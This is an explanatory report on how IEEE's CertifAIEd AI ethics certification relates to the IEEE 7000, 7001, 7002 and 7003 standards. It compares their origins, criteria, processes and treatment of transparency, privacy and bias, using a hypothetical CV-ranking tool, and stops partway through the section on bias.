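# IEEE CertifAIEd and the IEEE 7000 standards: how the AI ethics certification relates to IEEE 7000, 7001, 7002 and 7003

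## What CertifAIEd and the IEEE 7000 standards are, and how they are connected

IEEE CertifAIEd is a programme that certifies AI products, and the people who assess them, against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The IEEE 7000 series is a set of technical standards on ethics in technology, four of which cover much of the same subject matter. Both come from the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), the part of the engineering body IEEE that publishes standards and runs certification programmes. IEEE is best known to the public for the standards behind Wi-Fi. Hessami (2024), the vice chair of CertifAIEd, reports in *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification* that IEEE has more than 400,000 members in over 160 countries.

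The evidence that CertifAIEd puts the IEEE 7000 series into practice is weaker than it appears. The connection is easy to assume because the two have the same publisher and cover the same subjects. Assessing the evidence requires defining a few terms.

A **consensus standard** is a document drafted by an open working group and approved by both a ballot and a board under IEEE SA's formal rules. **Conformity assessment** is any procedure for showing that a product, process or person meets stated requirements, such as a laboratory test or a checklist that a company fills in about itself. It is called **certification** when an independent third party checks and formally states that the requirements are met, and **self-declaration** when the organisation makes the statement about itself.

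Through CertifAIEd, IEEE SA certifies products against criteria that never went to a ballot. It can also publish a standard without certifying anyone against it. In IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification*, a certifier independently reviews the applicant's evidence before issuing the certificate. By contrast, IEEE 7002, the privacy standard, contains checklists that organisations can use to assess their own practices.

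### Ethically Aligned Design and the 7000 series

CertifAIEd and the IEEE 7000 standards both grew out of the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. According to IEEE's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)*, the Initiative brought together over 700 experts in ten years. Its main publication is *Ethically Aligned Design*, a book of principles and recommendations that circulated in draft from 2016 and had its first edition in 2019. The book's eight general principles include transparency and accountability.

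The book also contained proposals for standards. According to the catalogue text for IEEE 7001 from IEEE (2022), the group that wrote the transparency standard came into being "in direct response to a recommendation" in the book's section on principles. Other groups formed around the same time. A draft carries the letter P, for project, until IEEE SA approves it, so the bias standard was P7003 for most of its life. Hessami's list of the series in July 2024 ran to 15 titles, several of them still drafts. Four matter here:

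- The board of IEEE SA approved IEEE 7000-2021, the *IEEE Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design*, on 16 June 2021, and the association published it on 15 September 2021 and still lists it as active, as the entry from IEEE (2021) shows.
- IEEE 7001-2021, the *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, won approval on 8 December 2021, came out on 4 March 2022 and is active, according to IEEE (2022).
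- For IEEE 7002-2022, the *IEEE Standard for Data Privacy Process*, IEEE (2022) gives 9 February 2022 as the approval date, 19 April 2022 as the publication date, and active as the status.
- IEEE 7003-2024, the *IEEE Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations*, is the newest, with approval on 11 December 2024, publication on 24 January 2025 and active status in the entry from IEEE (2025).

The year in a standard's number is the year it was approved. Publication can come later, as it did for IEEE 7001-2021 (published in 2022) and IEEE 7003-2024 (published in 2025). IEEE 7000 is also an international standard, numbered ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022.

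### From ECPAIS to CertifAIEd

The certification programme started after the standards projects. IEEE SA authorised work on IEEE 7000 in June 2016 and on the transparency and privacy standards that December. In October 2018 it launched the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS), later renamed CertifAIEd. In its launch announcement, IEEE named transparency, accountability and the reduction of algorithmic bias as the programme's subjects. ITOps Times listed Accenture and the Finnish company Saidot.ai among the founding members.

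Volunteers had usable criteria within about a year. The bibliography of IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* lists draft reports, dated September 2019, from trials on two products, one that sorted customer emails and one that analysed the sentiment of texts. IEEE's *20191205 P7003 Draft Minutes* (2020) record that on 5 December 2019 Ansgar Koene, chair of the group drafting the bias standard, was writing up the ECPAIS bias work, due for completion that month. In February 2020 IEEE announced that the first phase was complete. The three original suites therefore date from around the end of 2019.

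Privacy criteria followed in a second phase. The first pilot was with Wiener Stadtwerke, the City of Vienna's utility company. IEEE notes in its account of the project that an applicant may choose any subset of the four suites for a given product, so a certificate can cover bias but not privacy. Hessami also describes a fifth suite, on responsible governance, but IEEE's programme page still lists four.

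### How a criteria suite is built

IEEE SA describes each suite in a public document called an ontological specification. The four documents follow the same template, so IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* can serve as an example of the others.

A group of volunteer experts from law, computer science, auditing and other fields starts with the quality it wants to certify, then identifies what promotes it (**drivers**) and what works against it (**inhibitors**). IEEE says it includes inhibitors because staffing, management, technical limits and culture can frustrate good intentions. The bias, accountability and privacy groups each held 16 workshops to draw up their diagrams of drivers and inhibitors.

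The experts then turn each driver and inhibitor into one or more **ethical foundational requirements** (EFRs). An EFR consists of a requirement and the evidence an applicant must show for it. Each EFR has three labels.

The first label is normative (mandatory) or instructive (recommended). The second is the **duty holder**, the party that must meet the requirement. The five duty holders are the developer, who designs a component or system; the integrator, who assembles and commissions the whole; the operator, who runs the service; the maintainer, who monitors, repairs and upgrades it; and the regulator, who enforces standards and laws. End users count as stakeholders but have no duties. The last label is an **impact level**. A low-impact system must meet the fewest requirements, a medium-impact system must meet more, and a system likely to harm anyone's health, safety, security or welfare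 must meet them all. A risk-profiling exercise at the start of the assessment determines the level.

The transparency suite has six drivers and three inhibitors. Together they yield 28 public requirements:

| Factor | Kind | Public EFRs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational governance, capability and maturity | Driver | 1 | Show a governance framework that secures legal responsibility and ethical accountability |
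| Clarity and consistency of operations | Driver | 4 | Document the design and give the public a summary of it |
| Awareness of interaction with an AI system | Driver | 3 | Let users opt out |
| Confidence in system behaviour | Driver | 8 | Log the outcome for every input and send the logs to a central server for audit |
| Accessible and fair control and feedback | Driver | 4 | Tell users how the organisation uses their data and with whom it shares them |
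| Upholding ethical transparency integrity | Driver | 2 | Map the system's ethical profile to the organisation's policies and values |
| Behavioural obfuscation | Inhibitor | 1 | Log every behaviour that may affect third parties and cover none of it up |
| Concern with liability | Inhibitor | 4 | Put transparency ahead of worry about legal exposure |
| Protection of trade secrets | Inhibitor | 1 | Never use trade secrets as grounds for avoiding transparency |

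The driver on awareness of interaction, for example, requires that users know whether the product contains an AI element, can opt out, and can challenge a decision effectively. As evidence, the applicant might show a pop-up notice, a way to reach a human operator and a procedure for challenges. An inhibitor also has requirements, but they limit something that works against transparency. For trade secrets, the applicant must produce a documented practice that explains each compromise it has made and gives transparency priority over intellectual property.

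Of the 28 requirements, 26 are normative. The two instructive ones concern simulating and modelling how the system will operate. All 28 apply to all five duty holders and start at low impact, so a low-impact product faces the whole public list. In the bias suite, by contrast, every public requirement is labelled high impact. Read literally, this means that none of them would apply to a low-impact product. An outsider can't tell from the published text which bias requirements such a product must meet.

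Part of the reason is that the public specifications contain only Level 1, the most general level of each suite, while certification uses the complete suite. The transparency and bias suites have three levels of detail, and the accountability and privacy suites have two. These levels are unrelated to impact levels. In its older description of the programme, IEEE treats the assessment criteria as intellectual property that partner organisations license. IEEE SA can also adapt a generic suite to the terms and priorities of a particular sector or culture, which it calls "profiling", so products in different industries may be assessed against different wording.

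### Whether the criteria come from the standards

Electronic Specifier's *How do you standardise AI ethics?*, an interview with Patrick Murray of IEEE SA's conformity assessment staff, gives a typical version of the claim that CertifAIEd derives from the 7000 series. It describes transparency, accountability, bias and privacy as the four pillars of IEEE 7000 and says CertifAIEd draws on them to evaluate companies.

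The passage about pillars is the journalist's paraphrase, and it fits the certification much better than the standards. The 15 titles on Hessami's list include standards on children's data, nudging, fail-safe design and the trustworthiness of news sources, but none on accountability. The article also dates IEEE's first look at AI ethics standards to 2018, two years after IEEE had authorised work on IEEE 7000. ECPAIS dates from 2018, so the article probably mixes up the histories of the certification and the standards.

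Other IEEE sources treat the certification programme and the 7000 standards as separate. At the 2018 launch, Konstantinos Karachalios of IEEE SA presented ECPAIS as a complement to the P7000 projects. A 2019 IEEE slide deck lists *Ethically Aligned Design*, the P7000 series and ECPAIS as separate initiatives, and Hessami's 2024 slides list the standards and the certification criteria separately within one "ecosystem". The older programme page includes the 7000 standards only among its links for further reading. IEEE's current product page traces the programme to stakeholder input since 2018 and does not mention the standards.

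There is stronger evidence that CertifAIEd and the IEEE 7000 standards share an origin in IEEE's Global Initiative and its book, *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE calls CertifAIEd a "key facet" of its Global Initiative and *Ethically Aligned Design* portfolio. That wording recurs in the other three specifications, and all four list the book in their bibliographies. The recommendation that led to IEEE 7001 is evidence of the same origin for the standards, and Horizon's *IEEE P70003 standard on algorithmic bias is published* also traces P7003 to the Global Initiative. But a shared origin doesn't show that the certification was derived from the standards, or the standards from the certification. It also explains most of the themes they share, including accountability, which is a principle in the book but not the title of any standard in the series.

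Then there are the people. The overlap is real, though uneven:

- **Ali Hessami** is technical editor of all four specifications, and IEEE lists him as chair of the working group for IEEE 7000.
- **Ansgar Koene** chaired both the CertifAIEd bias group and, as Horizon confirms, the P7003 working group.
- **Gerlinde Weger**, whom IEEE now lists as chair of the 7003 working group, sat on the CertifAIEd groups for transparency, bias and privacy.
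- **Eleanor (Nell) Watson** chaired the CertifAIEd transparency group and is a co-author of Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, a paper on the draft transparency standard. That shows involvement in P7001, though not that she held any office in its working group.

Alan Winfield (transparency) and Matthew Silveira (privacy), the listed chairs of the other two standards groups, do not appear as members of the corresponding CertifAIEd groups. The link is therefore closest for bias, where the same man ran both efforts at the same time.

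Even there, either group could have influenced the other. When Koene was due to finish the certification criteria, the standard was a long way from done. IEEE's *20200110 P7003 Draft Minutes* (2020) report no progress on the sections on representative data and evaluating outcomes, and one section still needed a leader. According to the working group's description on IEEE's site, the published standard centres on a "Bias Profile", and one of the six drivers in the CertifAIEd bias suite is "maintaining bias profile". If one group borrowed the term, it may well have been the standard's working group, since the certification group finished first and the standard took five more years. The early drafts of P7003 would settle who used the term first.

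Each CertifAIEd specification contains a notice that the document is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD" and has not gone through the consensus process. This settles the status of the criteria, but it is weak evidence that they weren't derived from the IEEE 7000 standards, since rules copied from a standard wouldn't themselves be a standard. IEEE also calls the criteria "independently developed" in the sentence that introduces each bibliography. The natural reading is that the experts wrote the criteria themselves and used the listed sources to check them. But the bibliographies also include *Ethically Aligned Design*, so the phrase can't rule out influence from the listed sources.

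The bibliographies are better evidence. None of the four lists a 7000-series standard, although the bias group cites seven standards from other families, including ISO 9001 on quality management and two that IEEE published jointly with international bodies. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability* and *Ontological Specification for Ethical Privacy* have short bibliographies of policy documents and academic papers.

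The dates partly explain the omission. The first three suites existed by about the end of 2019, eighteen months before IEEE 7000 was approved and five years before IEEE 7003 was. They could not have been based on the finished standards, though Koene and Hessami would have known the drafts. But the published specifications are later than the original criteria. The transparency bibliography includes a guide dated 26 July 2021, and the opening line of that suite's first requirement calls the requirements "privacy" ones, apparently a leftover from the later privacy suite. So the editors were still working on the text after IEEE 7000 had been approved, with the chair of its working group as their technical editor, and they left it off the list. The omission is therefore of some significance for IEEE 7000, but it means little for the transparency, privacy and bias standards, which may not have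 existed yet when the lists were closed.

Based on the public evidence, CertifAIEd and the 7000 series are parallel projects that share a source and some authors. A requirement in one may have no counterpart in the other, so confirming a match requires comparing the texts.

That judgement covers Level 1. Any wording from a technical standard would probably be in the detailed criteria at Levels 2 and 3, which only licensees can check. The suites may also have been revised later. The top level seems to have stayed the same until mid-2024, since the drivers and inhibitors for transparency and bias in Hessami's slides match the specifications almost word for word. After that, IEEE SA worked with the German engineering association VDE, the French research institute IRT SystemX and the organisation Positive AI on a Joint Specification V1.0 for assessing trustworthy AI, which draws on CertifAIEd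 and two other frameworks. In its November 2024 announcement, IEEE said it wanted to expand CertifAIEd to help spread a label based on that specification. IEEE SA has also updated its certification for individuals, which IEEE still describes in terms of the same four criteria. Anyone revising the suites now can draw on all four finished standards, which were not all available when the suites were first written.

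## IEEE 7000-2021: a process for finding values, against a fixed list of criteria

IEEE 7000-2021 describes how a project team can find out which values a new system affects and build those values into the design. It has no list of values that every system must satisfy, so its method can be compared with that of a CertifAIEd criteria suite, but the two cannot be matched line by line.

IEEE 7000's method is called **value-based engineering**. Sarah Spiekermann, who heads the Institute for Information Systems and Society at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, sketched it in a 2016 book and then served as vice chair of the IEEE 7000 working group under Ali Hessami. She writes in *Technology and Society* that the group answered over a thousand comments from three ballots before IEEE approved the seventh draft. A joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies,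 later adopted the text through a fast-track procedure. The adopted version, *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022), was published in November 2022 and reproduces the IEEE document, including its clause numbers. IEEE offers its own edition free through its GET programme.

### From concept to design

The standard has five processes, in clauses 7 to 11. The Art of Service's *IEEE 7000*, a third-party summary, lists eight project roles in clause 6, including a top management champion, a risk lead, a user advocate and a transparency manager. The least familiar role is the **Value Lead**, who knows both moral philosophy and system development and guides the team. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, stress that engineers, product managers and executives all share responsibility for ethics, so the Value Lead is not "the person in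 charge of ethics".

Clause 7 produces a **concept of operations**, a broad statement of what the organisation intends the system to do. The team studies where people will use the system, identifies everyone it could affect, and gathers social, legal and environmental information on whether the idea is feasible. It also examines how much control it will have over the system and the outside services it relies on. A supplier that refuses access to its technology may undermine a value the team wants to protect. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that the organisation may then have to drop the supplier or build the component itself, which can be expensive.

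In clause 8 the team and a wide group of stakeholders look for values by asking three questions, each based on a moral theory:

- What benefits and harms would follow if people used the system at scale? (utilitarianism)
- How would long-term use affect the character of the people involved? (virtue ethics)
- Which personal principles does the system touch that the team would want to preserve in society? (duty ethics)

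The team soon has many answers, so it groups them. A **core value** is something people want for its own sake, such as privacy, and a **value quality** is a concrete way in which the system could support or undermine it, such as informed consent. For a Viennese telemedicine start-up, students found 54 possible harms to values and 63 possible benefits. *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann, 2021) reports that grouping these gave 13 core values. After grouping the answers, the team fills gaps using law and philosophy, since stakeholders worried about privacy name far fewer aspects of it than data protection law covers.

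Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values by seven criteria. One is that the organisation must not use people merely as a means to an end. Another is that its leaders must be able to accept responsibility for the ranking according to their own principles. The result is an approved list of value priorities.

Under Clause 9, the project team turns each pairing of a core value and a value quality into an **ethical value requirement** (EVR). For informed consent, Spiekermann and Winkler suggest that a user must be able to consent easily, with information that is instantly accessible and understandable to a layperson. The team writes EVRs for one system, whereas IEEE's volunteers wrote CertifAIEd's EFRs in advance for all systems. Stakeholders check the EVRs, and the team derives system requirements from them.

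Clause 10 covers risk-based design. The team identifies what could stop the system from meeting each EVR and chooses a **control** against each threat, which can be a technical feature or an organisational rule. Where health, security or another critical value is at stake, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and documents any remaining risk.

Clause 11, on managing transparency, runs alongside the other clauses and covers how to share information about the system's ethical content with stakeholders. Most of that information is in the Value Register, where a numbered chain links each core value to its value qualities, EVRs, threats and controls. An auditor can use the chain to trace a feature back to the value behind it or to check whether anyone acted on a given value.

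### A worked example: the hospital robot

*Incorporating Ethical Considerations into the Design Process*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, argues for IEEE 7000 using the case of Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old with chronic lung disease who was admitted to a hospital in Fremont, California, in March 2019. A robot with a video screen rolled into his intensive care room, and a doctor on the screen told him that he would die within days. Quintana was hard of hearing in one ear and the robot couldn't reach the other side of the bed, so his daughter had to repeat the news. The article proposes geofencing, which triggers an action when a device crosses a set boundary. An alert would tell the family before a robot entered, and they could ask that it deliver only minor news.

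The daughter's complaint and the alert come from the article. The other entries in this table illustrate how a team could connect them.

| Link in the chain | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder's statement | Such news "should be done by a human being and not by a machine" |
| Core value | Dignity |
| Value quality | Hearing grave news from someone in the room |
| EVR | The family knows of a robot visit in time to restrict it, and the doctor knows their wishes before speaking |
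| Threat | The robot arrives unannounced, or the doctor has not seen the family's wishes |
| Technical control | A geofence triggers an alert to the family, and the call starts only after the doctor has opened their instructions |
| Organisational control | A clinician always gives terminal news in person |

Writing out the chain exposes weaknesses in the proposed remedy. The daughter wanted a human to deliver the news, and a hospital rule would achieve that more directly than an alert. Spiekermann and Winkler make the general point that some EVRs need a management decision, such as hiring enough staff, whatever the technology does. The alert also wouldn't solve the hearing problem, and it would let a family decide what a patient hears, which could conflict with the patient's right to know. A team that checks the value against medical law and ethics, as expected under clause 8, should notice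 this before anyone writes code.

### Claiming conformity

Clause 4 of IEEE 7000 sets the terms for claiming conformity. Under Clause 1.5, "shall" marks a mandatory requirement "from which no deviation is permitted", and "should" marks a recommendation. A team that skips a mandatory step, such as one in value elicitation, therefore can't claim full conformity, even if it completes every other step. The annexes are informative, so they add guidance but no obligations. The standard also has no normative references, so a project can conform to IEEE 7000 without meeting IEEE 7001, 7002 or 7003.

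An organisation that has followed only part of IEEE 7000, such as clauses 7 and 8, can claim conformity for that part only if clause 4 provides a basis, and it should name the processes the claim covers. *Application of Systems Engineering Standards*, in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, explains that some process standards let an organisation claim "tailored" conformance to an adapted set of requirements, but this does not establish that IEEE 7000 does.

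### Evidence that the method finds more values

Bednar and Spiekermann (*The Power of Ethics*, 2023) tested the value-elicitation step on 71 master's students. Twelve worked on an app for bicycle couriers, 24 on a smart teddy bear and 35, in 18 teams, on the telemedicine platform. Everyone first drew up a product roadmap, the usual industry plan of features over time. Several weeks later, after six hours of teaching on moral theory, they analysed the same product using the three ethical questions. The researchers counted an idea from the second task only if it had not come up in the first.

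The roadmaps contained 5.4 ideas about values on average, and the ethical analyses added 17.8 new ones. The students also thought of about five groups of stakeholders beyond the two or so in their roadmaps. The roadmaps mentioned no harms, while the ethical analyses mentioned ten on average.

Differences between the two tasks weaken that last result. In the ethical task, students had to identify harms, while in the roadmap task they had to consider technology, competitors and user needs. They also did the tasks in a fixed order, so they knew the product better by the second one. A control group asked to list harms without any moral theory would show how much the theories contribute. The trial ended with ideas for product features, so it provides no evidence on whether clauses 9 to 11 lead to better finished systems.

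Publicity for the standard has gone further than this. In its launch release, IEEE reported that "test users" found ten issues per person and called this a massive improvement on technical roadmaps. The test users were probably these students, since the number closely matches the trial result. Spiekermann and Winkler, citing an earlier version of the research, write of ten times more harm detection, but a ratio can't be calculated from a baseline of zero.

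There is less evidence from working companies. After a case study on UNICEF's Yoma platform, its chief technology officer estimated that the method changes 80–85% of how one designs a system, and would use it again. At the telemedicine company, managers had settled the business purpose before the analysis and were reluctant to change it.

### How the two approaches differ

According to IEEE, a CertifAIEd assessor supplies the criteria that fit the product's risk profile and the chosen suites, so the applicant doesn't have to look for values. IEEE 7000 teams do, but they get some guidance, because they must consider existing ethical guidelines and an annex describes typical ethical values. CertifAIEd also allows some flexibility, since IEEE can adapt its wording to a sector. Still, an IEEE 7000 project can end up with dignity as its top priority, and none of CertifAIEd's four suites is about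 dignity.

A project conforms to IEEE 7000 through the way it designs a system, while CertifAIEd assesses the system itself and what its developer, operator and maintainer do. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) caution that following the IEEE 7000 processes "cannot guarantee" an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral abilities and choices of the people using those processes.

IEEE 7000 therefore concentrates on concept and design, while CertifAIEd's duties extend to daily operation and repair. A team using IEEE 7000 can still repeat the analysis when it modifies a running system, and can record in the Value Register whether the intended values were achieved. IEEE 7000 works less well for a product with no definite use, such as a generic camera system or a computer chip. By the same logic, it suits a chatbot for medical advice better than the general-purpose language model the chatbot runs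 on.

IEEE 7000 gives an organisation a record of its reasoning but no score. According to IEEE, the certifier's report in CertifAIEd states how far the product meets each criterion. An ethical value requirement (EVR) can include a measurable threshold that a certifier could test, but the team sets that threshold itself. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) list the difficulty of measuring how ethical a system is among the method's challenges.

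### Poor values and missing values

A firm could follow every step of IEEE 7000 and still choose poor values, because it selects the stakeholders and its own executives approve the ranking of values. Spiekermann replies that using three moral theories makes it harder to overlook a harm, that a broad group of stakeholders takes part, and that the ranking has to fit the law and international agreements. If the likely harms outweigh the benefits, the project team and management should decide not to invest.

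These checks work well against carelessness. They work less well against a firm that wants a particular answer, since it can invite agreeable stakeholders and still decides for itself whether to abandon a product. The law is the strongest check, but the firm has to obey it with or without the standard. The written record is a better defence, because a firm that ranks profit above safety has to write that down. Regulators and certifiers can then challenge the ranking, but only if they can see the Value Register.

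CertifAIEd has the opposite problem, because a fixed list of criteria can miss what matters. Spiekermann gives an example from 2017. When a user said "I am so sad", Amazon's Alexa wished it had arms to cuddle with, while its Russian counterpart, Yandex, replied that nobody had promised life would be fun. A company could satisfy every criterion on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy without considering whether children should grow up with the compassion of the first reply or the toughness of the second. The criteria would also miss the hospital robot. CertifAIEd's public transparency criteria let users opt out of dealing with an AI element, but the robot was a video link to a human doctor.

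Spiekermann also argues that lists distort what people notice. One group of students read a list of values that included privacy, then named privacy as the main ethical issue in a system for tracking elderly customers inside a fashion shop. Another group had no list, visited the shop and talked to the customers, who cared most about getting help. This is weak evidence against lists, because meeting the customers may explain the different result, even without the effect of the list.

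Open-ended searches can miss values too. In the student trial, environmental values made up only 1.1% of the value ideas from the ethical analyses, although one of the products was a delivery service and another a plastic-and-electronics toy. A list with an entry for the environment would have prompted the students to consider it. In the fashion shop, the later check against law and established principles would move privacy back up the ranking. Value-based engineering therefore also uses lists, but after people have given their own ideas.

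### The Case for Ethics and shared evidence

CertifAIEd and IEEE 7000 both use a document called a Case for Ethics. In CertifAIEd, the applicant writes it to argue that the system and its use are ethically sound, with evidence for each applicable criterion. Annex I of IEEE 7000 covers it, and The Art of Service also places it in clause 11.3(c), as a way to tell others what information the project has collected.

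This and the "bias profile" are among the most specific links in wording between the certification and the standards. The most likely explanation is that Hessami worked on both. Ansgar Koene and Eleanor Watson, who chaired CertifAIEd groups, also belonged to the balloting group for IEEE 7000. We can't tell from the name alone which project used it first, and both may have adapted it from "safety case", an established engineering term for an evidence-based argument that a system is safe.

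An IEEE 7000 project would give a CertifAIEd applicant a head start, although the contents are not interchangeable. The Value Register could support the transparency criteria on documenting the design and on mapping the system's ethical profile to the organisation's values. Records from clause 11 could help show that the organisation has a governance framework. The applicant would still have to sort this material by criterion and add evidence from the running system, such as logs of outcomes and a working opt-out. For the hospital robot, the alert might count as evidence of openness towards the family, but the rule that a clinician gives terminal news in person would not clearly support any criterion.

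## Transparency, privacy and bias: the standards and the certification criteria compared

A hypothetical company sells a tool that compares each job applicant's CV with the records of people the employer has hired before, then gives the recruiter a ranked list with scores. The company wants to conform to IEEE 7001, 7002 and 7003 and to apply for a CertifAIEd certificate in all four subjects. It can reuse some of its evidence, but a standard and a criteria suite often require different things of the tool even when they cover the same subject.

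### Transparency: five audiences against one list

IEEE 7001 applies to software as well as robots. In their description of the 2021 draft, Winfield and colleagues list chatbots and loan recommendation systems among the systems it covers, so the ranking tool is in scope. The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision, and in a form the recipient can understand. A recruiter and a court expert need different information, so the standard grades a system separately for five audiences, on a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most a system can achieve).

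| Audience | Transparency levels in the draft |
|---|---|
| Users | 1: a manual. 2: an interactive guide or simulation. 3: an answer to "why did you just do that?" 4: an answer to "what would you do if…?" |
| General public and bystanders | 1: the system identifies itself as an autonomous system. 2: people can find out what data it collects. |
| Safety certifiers | The lowest level requires documents showing how the developer tested the system. Higher levels may require a simulation, the source code, or details of the training data. |
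| Accident investigators | 1: a recording of events. 2: a time-stamped log of inputs, commands and outputs. 3: a log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions. 4: the reasons for those decisions. 5: tools for visualising the log. |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 1: certified quality management. 2: an ethical risk assessment. 3: processes for ethical governance. 4: complete audit trails. |

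The rows for users and investigators give the draft's wording for robots. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), published after IEEE approved the standard, describes the same five-group structure. The final text may differ in detail. For instance, the draft left level 5 for users undefined, while IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* mentions five levels for every audience.

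At each level, the assessor checks whether the required property is demonstrably present. The levels build on each other for most audiences but not for users, so a designer can offer users the interactive guide without the manual.

In 2021, IEEE 7001's transparency levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now answer "why did you rank her fourth?" fluently, but the answer doesn't meet the standard's definition of transparency if the model made up a plausible reason afterwards, because such a reason is neither honest nor relevant to the cause of the ranking.

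Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. The ranking tool could therefore comply because it comes with a manual for recruiters, even if applicants never learn that the tool exists. Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement of compliance misleading. The proper result is a **System Transparency Assessment**, which lists the levels reached for each audience and the evidence for them. Their example, a fictional robot teddy bear, reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public and level 2 for the other three groups.

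A company can also use the standard before it builds anything, by writing a **System Transparency Specification** that sets a target for each audience. The draft doesn't set the targets itself, and says they should follow from an ethical risk assessment. In a second example, the makers of a hospital vacuum cleaner also record why they don't need certain higher levels. A similar record would be useful for the ranking tool, because the company would have to justify in writing any decision to give applicants less transparency than it gives recruiters.

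It isn't obvious whether the applicants count as users or as members of the public. The recruiter operates the tool and is clearly a user. An applicant who uploads a CV to a portal might be a user too, but one whose CV arrives by email looks more like a member of the public. This matters because the "why" function is a level for users. If the company treats applicants as the public, it can score well on transparency to recruiters without ever telling applicants why they were rejected.

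CertifAIEd's transparency suite gives applicants more, because its rules cover telling users about the AI and letting them opt out or challenge a decision. The suite doesn't define "user" precisely either, but IEEE describes end users in the bias suite as "those impacted by the AIS" (autonomous intelligent system), which plainly includes applicants. If the transparency suite uses the word the same way, an applicant could have a human read the CV instead, and the company couldn't refuse to explain a ranking by calling its scoring method a trade secret.

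The suite also covers the organisation behind the tool. As evidence of governance, IEEE lists an organisation chart that includes the supply chain and named posts for risk management and legal compliance. Some of the other evidence it lists is odd. One item is the absence of court cases about the product's transparency, which is easy for a new product to show because there has been little time for anyone to sue. Another is a commitment by the company's lawyers to put transparency first, which may conflict with their duty to protect their client.

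IEEE 7001 goes further than CertifAIEd on explanation. CertifAIEd's public transparency criteria require a log of the outcome for every input, which is roughly what IEEE 7001's level 2 for investigators involves. They don't require the reasons for each outcome, which IEEE 7001 adds at level 4, or a function that answers questions. If an applicant alleges discrimination, a log of inputs and scores would show an investigator that she ranked fourth, but not why.

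The two schemes therefore protect against different failures. CertifAIEd requires a company to meet a broad set of mandatory requirements, so it can't make up for a missing opt-out with an excellent manual. IEEE 7001 defines increasing levels of transparency for each audience, but the first level is easy to meet and the company chooses how far to go beyond it.

The word "level" can cause confusion because IEEE 7001 and CertifAIEd use it differently. A transparency level in IEEE 7001 measures how much a system reveals to one audience, so the ranking tool has five results, one for each audience. An impact level in CertifAIEd measures how much harm the system could do. The tool could be high-impact and still have transparency level 1 for recruiters. CertifAIEd also calls its public criteria "Level 1" and scores evidence from 1 to 5. A seller who advertises "level 3 transparency" should name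 the scheme and, for IEEE 7001, the audience.

### Privacy: personal data and the "inner sphere"

IEEE 7002 sets requirements for an engineering process for products, services and systems that use the personal data of employees, customers or other outside users. Its published scope runs from policy through development and quality assurance to the stage where the product delivers value. The standard includes a use case, a data model, procedures, diagrams and self-assessment checklists.

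The main tool is the **privacy impact assessment**, a structured study of how a project could affect people's privacy. The team uses it first to identify where the product needs privacy controls and later to confirm that the controls are in place. For the ranking tool, the first use might show that recruiters can see the home addresses of people they will never interview, and the team could decide to hide those addresses. The later check would confirm that the finished product hides them. The company would then have the assessment, a description of the data it holds and completed checklists.

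CertifAIEd's privacy suite uses a broader concept of privacy. IEEE describes privacy as "the inner sphere of life", which includes a person's physical space, online life and thoughts, together with the public identity of individuals, groups and communities. Its definition of ethical privacy is based on autonomy and self-determination, and the notes add human dignity. IEEE intends the criteria to go beyond legal requirements, partly because privacy law differs between countries.

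Several requirements reflect this wider idea:

- The company must keep people informed about what its system can infer from their data, now and in the foreseeable future. It must also carry out market research to find out where their understanding falls short.
- It must publish its policy on dealing with governments and law enforcement. If the law stops it from revealing an official intrusion, it must be as open as it lawfully and safely can.
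- If it sells the system into a regime that is out of line with the expectations of the people who supplied the data, it must provide a new system trained on data from users who have approved.
- Anyone who supplies the system must give its operators step-by-step instructions for shutting it down.

Inference is the most important of these for job applicants. A tool might guess from a gap in a CV that an applicant had been ill or had a child. The suite covers this danger under "overreaching", which includes drawing unreasonable inferences from isolated data points. But the two public requirements under that heading concern informing people and researching their expectations. Read literally, they would let the company keep guessing who has had a child as long as applicants know about it.

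Similarly, the definition of privacy covers groups and communities, but no public requirement protects a group as a whole. Suppose the tool learned that applicants from one neighbourhood tend to leave their jobs early. It could lower the scores of everyone who lives there without revealing anything private about any one of them. In that case, the bias suite would help more than the privacy suite. The detailed criteria at Level 2 may fill the gap, but the public requirements are much narrower than the definition.

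The privacy suite is also in tension with the transparency suite. When the company retires the tool, it must ensure that all inputs and outputs from the tool's lifetime are deleted. The transparency logs consist of those inputs and outputs, and an applicant who sues over discrimination would want them. The privacy suite also requires the company to follow local law on personal data when it retires the tool, so a legal duty to retain hiring records could conflict with the instruction to delete everything. The public criteria don't explain how to resolve this. A sensible company would agree a retention period with the assessor before building the logging system.

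Work under IEEE 7002 would help with the certification, but a completed checklist wouldn't be enough. CertifAIEd's evidence on governance includes certification to "some other quality standard", and a self-assessment can't provide that. The privacy impact assessment would be more useful, because CertifAIEd requires evidence that the company has looked for ways data could leak and acted to prevent leaks.

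### Bias: the same permission, different duties

IEEE 7003-2024 and the CertifAIEd bias suite both treat some bias as legitimate. In its description of the final standard, IEEE distinguishes "productive bias", which a team should optimise, from harmful bias, which it should reduce. CertifAIEd's definition likewise includes a "positive ethical bias" that steers a system towards fair outcomes. Its notes add that nobody can avoid bias completely, because every input correlates at least slightly with some protected characteristic, such as race or sex.

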